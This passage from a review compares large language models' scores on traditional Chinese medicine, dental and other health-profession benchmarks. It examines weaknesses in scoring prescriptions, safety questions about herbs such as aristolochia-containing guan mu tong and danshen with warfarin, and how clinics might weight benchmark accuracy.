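The team writes that no model comes close to saturating the benchmark, but it tested no frontier model and nothing above 14.8 billion parameters. Larger models do far better on similar examinations. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), which includes GPT-5, found this for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *Lingdan-V2* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 95.5% on a set of TCM licensing questions and 81.0% on the hardest of them, while Lingdan-14B-R1, a 14-billion-parameter model specially trained on TCM, scored 91.7% and 67.0%. A clinic limited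 to small models could therefore do better than Qwen2.5-14B's 78% might suggest, though the two sets of questions differ.

High scores on multiple-choice questions do not carry over to questions without options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from their medical questions, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models with medical training lost the most. The practitioners in *TCMQA* had the same five options as the models, so it is unknown whether the models or the practitioners would lose more accuracy without them, or when writing a prescription.

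## Herbal prescriptions and safety: what counts as a right answer in traditional Chinese medicine

After identifying a patient's pattern, a TCM practitioner writes a list of herbs with a dose for each, and a colleague might reasonably write a different list. Examinations avoid this difficulty by asking only questions with a fixed answer. Prescribing benchmarks have to deal with it, and how their designers do so strongly affects the models' scores.

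### Writing a prescription and recognising one

*LingLanMedBench* has 25,620 items in 13 subtasks, from licensing questions to whole cases. Its team tested 14 open-weight and proprietary models. For the prescribing tasks, the team selected 2,000 cases from more than 13,000 records by over 300 well-known TCM physicians. In one version, the model reads the patient's notes and writes the pattern, treatment principle, herbs and doses. In the other, it picks the physician's pattern, principle and prescription from five options each.

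The table gives the scores of six models, with scores on a "hard subset" of 400 items per subtask in brackets. The licensing and recognition scores are percentages of correct answers. The writing score is F1, which measures overlap with the physician's list of herbs. All models except GPT-5 are open-weight.

| Model | Licensing questions | Writing the prescription | Recognising the prescription |
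|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.5 (81.0) | 32.2 (17.8) | 90.0 (55.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0 (78.3) | 32.4 (18.4) | 89.1 (51.2) |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.0 (77.8) | 32.7 (19.0) | 88.7 (49.3) |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 (52.3) | 32.0 (20.3) | 90.6 (56.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 (30.3) | 26.9 (14.8) | 82.4 (36.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.1 (14.5) | 25.5 (14.8) | 78.5 (37.3) |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored eight points higher than GPT-5 on the licensing questions, but the two scored the same on prescriptions. Chinese models' lead on TCM examinations may therefore be a poor guide to how well they prescribe. The writing scores are also close together, with Qwen3-4B, a very small model, within six points of the best.

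The best overall score, DeepSeek-R1's, fell from 51.1 on the full benchmark to 31.9 on the hard subset. A drop was certain because the team picked the hard items from those on which these 14 models had done badly. This selection can also distort comparisons with other models. On the full set of licensing questions, BianCang-7B, a TCM model outside the 14, scored 88.9% and Qwen3-14B, one of the 14, scored 87.6%. On the hard subset, they scored 70.0% and 50.0%. Much of that 20-point gap probably arose because the team used Qwen3-14B's mistakes, but not BianCang-7B's, to choose the subset.

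The overall score also averages different measures, including accuracy and F1, so DeepSeek-R1's 51.1 doesn't mean it got half the items right. Qwen3-32B, another of the 14 models, wrote 46% of the items, which licensed practitioners then reviewed. It tied for first on single-choice questions about basic TCM knowledge, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B.

### Comparing two lists of herbs

For prescriptions, precision is the share of the model's herbs that the physician also prescribed, and recall is the share of the physician's herbs that the model listed. F1 combines them:

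F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a physician prescribes a classic six-herb formula for weak digestion, and a model proposes eight herbs:

| | Herbs |
|---|---|
| Physician | ginseng, atractylodes, poria, liquorice, tangerine peel, pinellia |
| Model | codonopsis, atractylodes, poria, liquorice, tangerine peel, astragalus, ginger, jujube |

The lists share four herbs, so precision is 50% (4/8), recall is 67% (4/6) and F1 is 57%. But practitioners often use codonopsis in place of ginseng. Counting that substitution as a match would raise the number of shared herbs to five and F1 to 71%.

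Qwen3-235B's F1 score of 32.7 means that roughly a third of the herbs it listed were on the physician's list, and that it included roughly a third of the physician's herbs. GPT-5 wrote longer lists and had almost the same F1, with a precision of 27.7% and a recall of 39.7%.

The team accepted some variation in names and reported scores under two rules. The first treats two names as the same if one contains the other, as "ginseng root" contains "ginseng". The second accepts a pair if the character-level F1 between their Chinese names is at least 0.7. Both rules are based only on how the names are written. Codonopsis (党参) and ginseng (人参) share one of their two characters, which gives an F1 of 0.5, so substituting one for the other gets no credit.

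The same rules could give a dangerous mistake full credit. Mu tong (木通) is the stem of akebia, a climbing plant. Guan mu tong (关木通) comes from a species of *Aristolochia* and contains aristolochic acid, which causes kidney failure and cancer. The longer name contains the shorter one, and their character score is 0.8. A model that wrote guan mu tong where the physician had written mu tong would get full credit under either rule, unless the benchmark separates the two plants when it cleans up the names before scoring.

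The more lenient second rule made little difference to prescription scores but nearly doubled the best score for naming the pattern, from 11.9 to 22.9. The 2,000 cases contain 1,562 different patterns, so a model has to match one physician's wording for a diagnosis that may occur only once. When the models chose from five options, the best model got 86.9% of the patterns right.

The dose scores can also mislead. For herbs that appeared on both lists, the models' doses differed from the physician's by about four grams on average. That difference hardly matters for a mild herb but could matter a great deal for a toxic one used in small amounts, and the average treats both alike. The error was also counted as zero when no herbs matched, so TCMChat, a specialised TCM model, has a dose error of 0.0 alongside an F1 of about 1.

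### A reasonable prescription that doesn't match

LingLanMedBench points out that one patient may have several legitimate patterns and treatments. Yet it scores each case against a single physician's prescription, and no second physician prescribed for the same patients. Without that comparison, an F1 of 33 is very hard to interpret. If two experienced physicians typically shared a third of their herbs, the best models would be as close to a physician as another physician is, but they would be far behind if physicians usually shared two thirds. A very small model scores not far below the best ones, which could mean that the score has a low ceiling or that all the models do the task badly.

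Choosing a prescription from five options avoids part of the problem but is much easier than writing one. The four wrong options come from broadly similar cases, but the selection program chose the less similar of these, so the options are less likely to include a good alternative. Guessing also earns 20%. The difference between 32.7 and 90.6 therefore doesn't measure how much ability a model loses without the options. But the models can usually tell a suitable prescription from an unsuitable one, which would be useful for checking a draft.

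*MTCMB* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a TCM benchmark of 12 datasets, scores 100 prescribing cases differently, using the mean of F1, the Jaccard index (shared herbs divided by all the different herbs on the two lists) and a measure of how closely the lists agree in length. For the digestive example above, these are 57%, 40% and 75%, which average 57%. But six wrong herbs would still score 33%, because the list would have the right length. The models tested scored at most 41%, and GPT-4.1 scored 35% without examples in the prompt. Length alone could account for most of these scores, which are slightly higher than LingLanMedBench's.

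Kong and colleagues also asked experts to rate answers in three of their datasets, to see whether automatic scores could stand in for human judgement. On a dataset in which models named a treatment, a formula and its herbs, the correlation between expert ratings and automatic scores was 0.87. However, the researchers averaged the 14 models' results for each of 20 questions before comparing the scores. The correlation therefore shows that questions on which the models got higher expert ratings also tended to get higher automatic scores. It doesn't show that automatic scores can distinguish a good prescription from a bad one for the same patient.

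A more promising approach is to ask experts which of several prescriptions would be acceptable. For *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 examples, each with one pattern and six candidate prescriptions. TCM experts rated how well each candidate suited the pattern. The team then trained a model on these ratings to score new prescriptions, so two different prescriptions can both score well. Because the scoring model is built on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3 models were among the 15 tested, it would be worth having human raters check the final scores. The score also reflects only how well the herbs suit the pattern, so a prescription that is unsuitable for the patient can still score well.

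Few studies so far have had experts judge models' advice directly. The LingLanMedBench team cites a study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) as evidence that general-purpose models can agree closely with TCM experts on diagnosis and treatment. But the team calls this evidence narrow and dependent on "single-case, manual adjudication". Experts can recognise a good alternative prescription, which a program that matches names can't, but a few hand-marked cases can't show how often a model's advice would be acceptable.

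Newer models may not solve the problem either. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models identified the pattern in 200 cases. Two years of newer and larger models changed scores by between −0.03 and +0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Format problems again accounted for some of the low scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often failed to finish its reasoning, and a procedure that made it check each candidate pattern against the patient's signs raised its scores by about 0.27, entirely by getting it to finish. The same procedure lowered the scores of models that already answered properly. Removing the added TCM knowledge from the prompt made no difference to the scores. Kimi K3's results varied so much between runs that a patient asking twice could easily have received two different patterns.

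### What the safety questions cover

A prescription can match the physician's closely and still include a herb that the patient must not take. MTCMB therefore tests safety separately, with two sets of 50 questions each. In the first, models fill in blanks about toxic herbs, pregnancy and acupuncture, and the language model GLM-4-Air scores each answer from 0 to 1. The second is multiple choice, with four options per question. The next table compares these scores with the models' accuracy on 4,800 practice examination questions. None of the prompts included examples.

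| Model | Practice examinations | Safety, fill in the blank | Safety, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 94.2 | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.2 | 85.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 90.5 | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 82.3 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| o4-mini | 74.4 | 55.3 | 54.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| DISC-MedLLM | 32.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

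(DeepSeek-R1 had the highest safety average, 87.9, when its prompt included examples. Its results without examples are identical to DeepSeek-V3's on all 12 datasets, which is probably a copying error.)

Examination scores did not consistently predict safety. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model with special medical training, beat GPT-4.1 by seven points on the examinations but trailed it by 20 on the fill-in questions. DISC-MedLLM's score of zero is almost certainly due to answers in the wrong format.

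Even Doubao got five of the 50 multiple-choice questions wrong, and with so few questions its true error rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Kong and colleagues report that all the models frequently missed rare contraindications and restrictions that depend on the patient's circumstances. They don't count these failures, but practitioners would most want a warning in rare cases. Partial marks on the fill-in questions can also hide a dangerous omission, as they can on TCMQA's questions with several correct options. MTCMB has no equivalent of GlobalDentBench's harm grades for dental advice.

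LingLanMedBench has no separate safety score, but it tests knowledge of ready-made Chinese medicines, including their contraindications. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 74.3% on single-choice questions and 48.0% under exact match on questions with several correct options. Both scores are much lower than its 95% on licensing questions. This is a practical concern because people can take packaged medicines without seeing a practitioner.

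Li and colleagues' 300 cases cover a wider range of safety topics, including herbs that practitioners should not combine, herbs to avoid in pregnancy, and the toxicity, contamination and correct botanical identity of ingredients. However, none of their 14 categories is devoted to interactions between herbs and modern drugs, and MTCMB's description of its safety questions doesn't mention them. *RxSafeBench* (2025) does test drug interactions and contraindications, in 2,443 simulated consultations about medicines in general. Models had trouble taking these risks into account, especially when the conversation only implied them. For example, a patient might mention a heart valve operation but not the blood thinner that usually follows it.

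### Faithful to the tradition or supported by evidence

All these benchmarks depend on who is given the authority to decide which answers are right. *TCM-Eval* relies on the profession's own examination, which it calls the field's "de facto gold standard". Apart from the 600 new questions mentioned above, its 6,099 questions come from ten official examination papers set between 2003 and 2024. The team also trained its own model, ZMT-M1, on 384,807 textbook and mock-examination questions. ZMT-M1 scored 96.26%, compared with 89.04% for DeepSeek-R1, the model it was built on, and a pass mark of 60. The paper concludes that ZMT-M1 matches or even surpasses qualified practitioners.

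*Large Language Model Evaluation in Traditional Chinese Medicine for Stroke* (2025), a benchmark of 203 questions, argues that testing whether a model understands concepts such as qi and the meridians requires questions set within the tradition's own framework, because these concepts have no direct counterpart in modern medicine. Students preparing for the examination, practitioners checking a classical formula and historians all need an accurate account of what the textbooks teach, whether or not the treatments work.

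Experts can also apply this standard fairly consistently. Two experts marked the stroke benchmark's essays out of ten, and their marks were within one point of each other for 35 of 40 answers. Which model looks more faithful still depends on the question format. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions by 70.1% to 52.6%, but GPT-4o earned 90.5% of the marks for interpreting classical texts, compared with 73.5% for DeepSeek-R1, although that part had only ten questions.

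This standard is weak because an examination key can be out of date or wrong. *TCM-Eval* includes an example from the modern medicine part of the TCM examination, a question about which test doctors most commonly use to confirm epidemic meningitis. DeepSeek-R1 chose a culture of the spinal fluid. ZMT-M1 chose a smear from the spots on the skin, which matches the key, and *TCM-Eval* attributes R1's answer to a lack of TCM knowledge. But laboratories usually confirm this disease by culture or by detecting the bacterium's DNA, so many doctors would agree with R1. ZMT-M1's training kept a line of reasoning only if it led to the answer in the key, so the model would have learned to argue for any mistake in the key.

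Another standard for a right answer is clinical evidence that the treatment helps and doesn't do unacceptable harm. A patient with a urinary infection who asks what to take usually wants to know what will help them get better, and an accurate account of what a classical text recommends doesn't tell them that. "Traditional practitioners use this herb for damp heat" can be true even if the herb does nothing for the infection. A benchmark that tests only knowledge of traditional use therefore can't show that a model's recommendations are effective or safe.

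A model could pass the first test and fail the second by recommending a traditional formula that can contain aristolochic acid. Long dan xie gan tang, a formula for damp heat with painful urination, includes mu tong. For years, much of the mu tong sold in China was guan mu tong, an *Aristolochia* species that contains the acid. In the early 1990s, doctors in Brussels found that women who had taken slimming pills containing Chinese herbs were losing their kidney function. The manufacturer had used another *Aristolochia* plant in place of a herb with a similar name. Many of the women later needed dialysis or a transplant, and some developed cancer of the urinary tract. China withdrew its official standard for guan mu tong in 2003.

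A model that recommended the formula with "mu tong" without further detail could get full marks for knowing the tradition, but a safe answer would name akebia as the plant to use and warn against the *Aristolochia* species. If answers were scored against an old casebook whose physician had prescribed guan mu tong before its dangers were known, a model that left it out would even lose marks for giving a safer answer.

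Even the correct herb can interact dangerously with a modern drug. Practitioners use danshen, the root of a species of sage, for "blood stasis", a pattern they often find in people with heart disease. Doctors have documented bleeding and dangerously slow clotting in patients who took it with warfarin, a blood thinner. The traditional list of incompatible herbs warns against combining danshen with false hellebore, a poisonous plant, but the list predates warfarin by centuries. A model could therefore identify the pattern, choose the textbook herb and follow every traditional rule, yet still endanger a patient who takes warfarin.

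Clinical evidence is also a limited standard for marking answers. Practitioners adjust prescriptions to each patient, which makes them hard to test in trials, and many formulas have never had a good trial. If an answer counted as right only when strong trials supported it, the correct reply to a large share of TCM questions would be that nobody knows. Such a test would reward a model for acknowledging gaps in the evidence but would barely measure its knowledge of the subject.

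Evidence of harm is easier to use because practitioners of both kinds of medicine can accept that a plant destroys kidneys without settling whether qi exists. A benchmark could therefore mark any prescription that contains an *Aristolochia* species as unsafe, however closely it matches a famous physician's. None of these benchmarks tests whether the rest of the prescription would help the patient.

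## What the cases share and why the gaps arise

Strong general models scored lower in dentistry, eye care and the practice of traditional medicine than on physicians' examinations from the same country. The table lists the newest frontier model with a separate score for each profession, or the newest open-weight models where researchers tested no frontier model. For Japan it also lists GPT-5, which scored much higher than the newest model there, Grok 4.20. The Taiwanese scores come from Luo and colleagues, the Japanese from Xun and colleagues, and the Korean from Hong and colleagues.

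| Profession | Newest model | Task | Human reference | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist, Taiwan | GPT-4 | Multiple choice | None | 21 below physicians |
| Dentist, Korea | o3 | Multiple choice | Average candidate, 78% | 7 below physicians |
| Dentist, Japan | GPT-5 / Grok 4.20 | Multiple choice, text | Pass marks | 5 / 13 below physicians |
| Dentist, Japan | GPT-5 / Grok 4.20 | Multiple choice, images | Pass marks | 23 / 35 below physicians |
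| Dentist, GlobalDentBench | GPT-5.4 and 11 others | Written cases | None | 59 below the same models' multiple-choice score |
| Optometrist, Taiwan | GPT-4 | Multiple choice | None | 26 below physicians |
| Orthoptist, Japan | GPT-5 / Grok 4.20 | Multiple choice, text | Pass marks | 5 / 23 below physicians |
| TCM practitioner, Taiwan | GPT-4 | Multiple choice | Two resident doctors, 70% and 78% on other papers | 40 below physicians |
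| Doctor of Korean medicine | o3 | Multiple choice | None | 17 below physicians |
| Herbal pharmacist, Korea | o3 | Multiple choice | None | 3 below physicians |
| TCM practitioner, mainland China | Qwen3.5-9B / Gemma-4-E4B | Multiple choice | Licensed practitioners, 65% | 17 above / 19 below practitioners |
| TCM prescribing | GPT-5 | Writing a list of herbs | One physician's prescription | No comparison with physicians' work |

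The gap between physicians' and dental examinations was 21 percentage points for GPT-4 in Taiwan and 5 for GPT-5 on Japanese text questions, but both models' error rates were at least three times as high in dentistry. GPT-4 got 10.1% of the physicians' questions and 30.7% of the dental questions wrong, while GPT-5 got 2.1% and 7.1% wrong. This suggests that newer models have improved in both professions without catching up in dentistry, though the comparison is rough because the two countries' examinations differ.

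### Facts that appear rarely in the training data

A common explanation for the gaps is that the models' training data contains less about some professions. The best evidence that this could matter comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which measured how a model's accuracy on general trivia questions depends on the number of training documents that cover the fact in question.

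Researchers used a program to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text, most of it English. They grouped thousands of trivia questions by the number of documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

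The counts are rough. Of 300 matching documents the researchers read, a third contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, so Kandpal and colleagues checked how accurately people answered one of the question sets. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, but they had the relevant text in front of them. Their accuracy therefore shows that the text was easy to understand but doesn't show that the facts were easy to know.

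The researchers got stronger evidence by retraining a model. They trained one with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained a second without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many matching documents in the original training text. Both models did badly on questions that had few. Removing the documents cut the training text by about 30%, so part of the drop may be due to the second model having less training overall.

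Facts that are common in one collection of web text also tend to be common in others. The document counts for the trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between five English collections. This could explain why models from different companies tend to be weak in the same professions.

The results for the health professions fit this account. Qwen models, which were probably trained on far more Chinese text, did much better on TCM questions than Gemma models of similar size. Some small models, such as o1-mini, had unusually large dental gaps, which is consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that small models get fewer rare facts right.

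However, nobody has counted the training documents that cover the material in any of these examinations. A question about a patient also often requires combining several facts, unlike a question about Dante's birthplace. The OLMo models would allow a direct test because their developer publishes the training data. Researchers could count the documents that cover each question in the dental and physicians' examinations, then check whether the gap disappears among questions with similar counts.

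Kandpal and colleagues were pessimistic about closing such gaps by making models larger. They extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on rare facts. No model is close to that size, yet GPT-5 answered 93% of the Japanese dental text questions correctly, so better training has probably achieved much of what they thought only size could.

### Adding dental material to a small model

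If a model does badly in dentistry because it lacks dental knowledge, supplying that knowledge should help. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *DentalBench* with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. They assembled 36,597 dental questions in English and Chinese, and used four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. They also collected 337 million tokens of dental textbooks, research articles and other medical texts.

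The researchers used this material in two ways. Fine-tuning continued the model's training on the practice questions. Retrieval left the model unchanged but searched the dental texts for the five most relevant passages and added them to the prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with two larger models for comparison.

| Model | Chinese, one correct option | Chinese, several correct options | English, one correct option |
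|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.63 | 19.19 | 41.77 |
| With fine-tuning | 54.58 | 25.60 | 47.90 |
| With retrieval | 54.45 | 21.35 | 48.74 |
| With both | 60.06 | 29.07 | 52.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.29 | 26.22 | 49.23 |
| GPT-4o | 64.86 | 37.30 | 73.98 |

Retrieval and practice questions each added about six points on Chinese questions with one correct option, and together they added 11.4. With both, the small model matched one more than twice its size. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods probably supplied different things. Retrieval can provide a missing fact, while practice questions also teach a model how examiners phrase their options.

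This supports the missing-knowledge account, but less strongly than it seems to. The researchers used the 337 million tokens of dental text only for retrieval, not to train the model. The training and test questions came from the same sources, and some Chinese questions came from textbooks, so a search of the dental textbooks may sometimes have found the passage a question was based on. The researchers also didn't test whether practice questions and textbooks raise scores just as much on physicians' questions. If they do, dentistry was not especially short of data.

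Retrieval seemed to help even more with written answers in Chinese. For definitions of dental terms, the score rose from 11.16 to 22.13. But this score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so it is weak evidence of whether the answers were correct. By the same measure, the unmodified Qwen2.5-3B beat GPT-4o on written answers in English.

### When extra medical training helps

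Most models with extra medical training did worse than their general counterparts on Taiwan's examinations, and the same was true in dentistry. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical scored 30% on Chinese dental questions, compared with 41% for the general model Llama-3.1-8B, and 46% on English ones, compared with 56%. In Japan, the best of eight medical models, Lingshu 32B, averaged 65.0% across the professions' text questions, while Qwen3.5 9B, a general model less than a third of its size, averaged 68.9%.

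These comparisons are somewhat biased against medically trained models. Developers usually build them by adding medical training to an existing general model, and a newer general model has often come out by the time researchers run a test. MedGemma 27B, for example, was built on Gemma 3, but Xun and colleagues compared it with Gemma 4, so some of the difference between them comes from Gemma 4 being newer.

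The medical models also made little use of images. When Xun and colleagues removed the pictures from the image questions, the medical models' scores hardly changed. Hulu-Med 14B got 8.7% of the questions right only with the picture and 9.7% right only without it, so the pictures slightly lowered its overall score. On questions whose answer options were themselves images, the medical models as a group did no better than guessing.

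Extra training has helped models most when it covered the profession being tested, as practice questions did for the examinations in Taiwan and mainland China. Training on general medical text helps much less with dentistry, because most of that text is about physicians' work.

### Language, images, rules, difficulty and scoring

Missing knowledge may explain some of the gaps, but language clearly affects scores too. On DentalBench, Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, another general model of similar size, by 19 points on the Chinese dental questions but trailed it by six on the English ones. The two sets contain different questions, but a difference in difficulty should have moved both models' scores in the same direction, so language or the content of the national curriculum must explain much of the reversal. Yet when Luo and colleagues translated the questions into English, GPT-4's dental gap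 in Taiwan shrank by only about four points and its TCM gap hardly changed.

Curriculum differences between mainland China and Taiwan are also a poor explanation for the low TCM scores. Qwen1.5-70B, which comes from a mainland company, did better than GPT-4 on Taiwan's TCM questions, so the two curricula probably share much of their material.

Images can't be the whole explanation either, since the gaps were large in Taiwan even though its questions had no images. They do matter a great deal for the best models, since GPT-5's dental gap was much larger on Japan's image questions. Giving GPT-5 a dentist's written description of each photograph would help to show whether it misreads the photographs or doesn't know what the findings mean. Models may also have trouble with spatial relationships, which would fit their low orthodontics scores on GlobalDentBench. However, those scores came from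 text questions, and a lack of orthodontic texts in the training data could also explain them.

Local regulations cause many errors in some tests, but a large gap can arise without them. OpenTWBench, an open collection of Taiwanese examination questions, notes that most Chinese-language benchmarks use mainland sources, so a model can do well on them without knowing how Taiwan licenses pharmacists. Luo and colleagues removed questions on regulations and still found a dental gap of 21 points for GPT-4. Korea's benchmark kept such questions, and GPT-4o's gap there was only seven points, though the countries and models differ.

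Harder examinations do not explain the dental gap in Korea well, because dental and medical candidates there scored about the same. They could explain much of the gap in Taiwanese optometry, for which there are no comparable human scores.

Scoring problems mostly affect weak models and can reverse a gap, as they probably did in Korea. In Japan, Hulu-Med 7B scored 44% on text questions for dentists and 23% on those for physicians, while the larger Hulu-Med 14B scored 53% and 70%. GPT-5 scored above 90% in both professions under a tolerant grading program, so wrongly formatted answers probably didn't cause its gap.

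No single cause explains all the cases. In dentistry, the gap most plausibly comes from missing knowledge and trouble with images, with language adding a few points to the gap. The evidence for missing or mistaken knowledge is stronger in TCM, because GPT-4's explanations contained so many errors about basic concepts. Optometry has too little data to choose between the explanations.

### Uneven results within medicine

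The physicians' score is an average across many medical specialties. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 questions that patients and doctors had posted in online medical communities, covering 38 specialties. A language model turned each verified physician's reply into a list of criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer might earn ten points for identifying norovirus as the likely cause of an illness and lose ten for recommending antibiotics. GPT-5.2 did best, with 39.2% of the available points.

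The models did relatively well in emergency medicine and in diseases of the digestive system and liver. Dentistry and oral surgery were among the weakest areas, along with children's surgery and allergy. This is useful evidence about dentistry because the dental questions came from the same kinds of source as the medical ones and were marked the same way. Yan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains less about the weak specialties, but they didn't measure this. The marking is also imprecise, since GPT-4.1's grades had a correlation of only 0.54 with two physicians' scores on 50 cases.

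Contamination is unlikely to explain such differences. Although 32 of the 38 models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended, the largest drop was only four points.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on written cases, 1,387 in total, from 17 specialties. Each model had to question a patient played by another language model, which answered only from the case record, and then name one diagnosis. The models were 13 to 39 percentage points less accurate this way than when they read the whole record at once. On 60 hard cases, three resident physicians averaged 48%, while five models averaged 27%.

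The next table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses in five of the specialties after at most 12 turns of conversation. UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT are the models with extra medical training.

| Specialty | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | UltraMedical | HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | 41.20 | 49.35 | 42.50 | 26.15 | 19.41 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 37.65 | 45.63 | 34.88 | 33.39 | 31.24 |
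| Internal medicine | 30.59 | 32.04 | 29.86 | 20.31 | 15.51 |
| Emergency medicine | 21.53 | 20.11 | 19.04 | 17.89 | 14.74 |
| Ophthalmology | 17.39 | 23.91 | 19.57 | 15.22 | 4.35 |

GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 24 points between dermatology and ophthalmology, while the best and worst of the five models were less than 17 points apart within internal medicine. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that differences between specialties are often at least as large as those between model families. Someone with an eye problem could therefore learn more from a model's ophthalmology score than from its overall ranking. However, the exact figures are uncertain because the samples were small. The ophthalmology percentages are consistent only with a sample of 46 cases, which would give GPT-4o a confidence interval of roughly 9% to 31%. Cardiology and rheumatology had fewer than ten cases each, too few for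 a meaningful score.

Medical training brought no consistent advantage in any specialty. HuatuoGPT did beat GPT-4o by 36% to 32% in the main experiment, which allowed up to 20 turns. A longer conversation is unlikely to explain this, because HuatuoGPT used only about ten turns on average, so it is hard to say which result better reflects its ability. On LiveMedBench, the medical model Baichuan M3 scored 25.6%, well below GPT-5.2 but above Gemini 3 Pro's 18.3%. This doesn't fit Yan and colleagues' statement that general models consistently do better.

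Emergency medicine was one of the strongest areas on LiveMedBench but one of the weaker ones in the simulated consultations. The two benchmarks used different models and cases, and they also set different tasks. Recognising an emergency from a complete description may be much easier than identifying it by asking questions, so a specialty's ranking may depend partly on what the test requires.

The amount of training data also may not determine the ranking. Textbooks and journals cover internal medicine extensively, yet all five models did better in dermatology. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that skin diseases often have distinctive signs and fewer plausible alternative diagnoses, which would make them easier to diagnose however much a model knows.

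The strongest models may now fail more often because they overlook a patient's particular circumstances than because they lack facts. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify why each of six models failed in its 100 worst cases. Neglect of the patient's circumstances accounted for 35% to 48% of the failures, rigid use of general guidelines for 22% to 32%, and gaps in knowledge for at most 17%. No physician checked these classifications, but they agree with the dental results, in which accuracy fell when a question depended on an individual patient.

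An experiment with retrieval supports the same conclusion. On cases from January 2026, access to medical references raised Qwen3-14B's score from 8.68% to 15.47% and GLM-4.5's from 16.19% to 20.45%, but GPT-5.2's only from 36.84% to 37.17%. Yan and colleagues write that this confirms the models failed because they lacked knowledge, which contradicts their own classification of errors. The two results are compatible if the weaker models lacked facts and GPT-5.2 mostly misapplied the facts it had.

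Retrieval is therefore more promising for a clinic that runs a small open-weight model than for one that already uses a frontier model. But even with the references, Qwen3-14B scored less than half as much as GPT-5.2 did without them.

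## From a test score to safe use: Utah's prescribing pilot and a trial with the public

GPT-4 answered 75.35% of EMPEC's questions correctly. Those questions come from Taiwan's examinations for twenty professions, and no clinic asks about the same subjects in the same proportions. A dental practice, for example, asks mostly about teeth and sometimes about drugs. GPT-4 did worse in dentistry than in most of the other professions, so its overall score makes it look more reliable there than it is.

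### Weighting the scores by a clinic's own questions

A practice can get a better estimate by weighting each profession's score by the share of its questions that belong to that profession:

expected accuracy = sum over professions of (share of questions × accuracy)

Suppose 80% of a dental practice's questions are about dentistry and 20% are about pharmacy. Luo and colleagues give GPT-4 scores of 69.27% for dentists and 75.86% for pharmacists, so the calculation is:

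0.80 × 69.27 + 0.20 × 75.86 = 55.42 + 15.17 = 70.59

The practice can expect about 70.6% of answers to be correct. That is about 294 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, compared with 247 based on the overall score. Because the test had a limited number of questions, the estimate has a margin of error of about three points. That margin is smaller than the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

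The next table shows the same calculation for four kinds of clinic. Each asks 80% of its questions about its own profession and 20% about pharmacy.

| Clinic | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 87.1% | 69.9% |
| Dentists | 70.6% | 54.7% |
| Optometrists | 66.5% | 53.1% |
| TCM practitioners | 55.2% | 62.7% |
| Overall EMPEC score | 75.35% | 63.24% |

GPT-4 is more accurate than its overall score for the physicians and less accurate for everyone else. The two models also rank in the opposite order for the TCM clinic.

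The calculation assumes that the clinic's questions are like the examination's in difficulty, subject and language. Real questions rarely come with answer options, so the true figures could be much lower. The calculation also assumes that each question belongs to one profession. Whether a patient on a blood thinner can have a tooth out is a question for both dentistry and pharmacy, and the model's accuracy on such questions may differ from its accuracy in either field. The clinic also has to know its own mix of questions, which it could learn by logging them for a few weeks. GPT-4 is out of date, so the example mainly illustrates the method.

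The same formula works for severe errors if a benchmark reports them by subject, as GlobalDentBench does. Its severe error rates were 2.19% in orthodontics and 14.15% for general health and drugs. If an orthodontist asked 80% of questions about braces and 20% about health and drugs, the health and drug questions would produce about 60% of the severe errors. A practice might therefore improve safety more by not using the model for drug questions than by choosing a model with a slightly higher dental score.

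### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

All these figures come from tests in which the model receives a complete question and its answer goes straight to a grader. In practice, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

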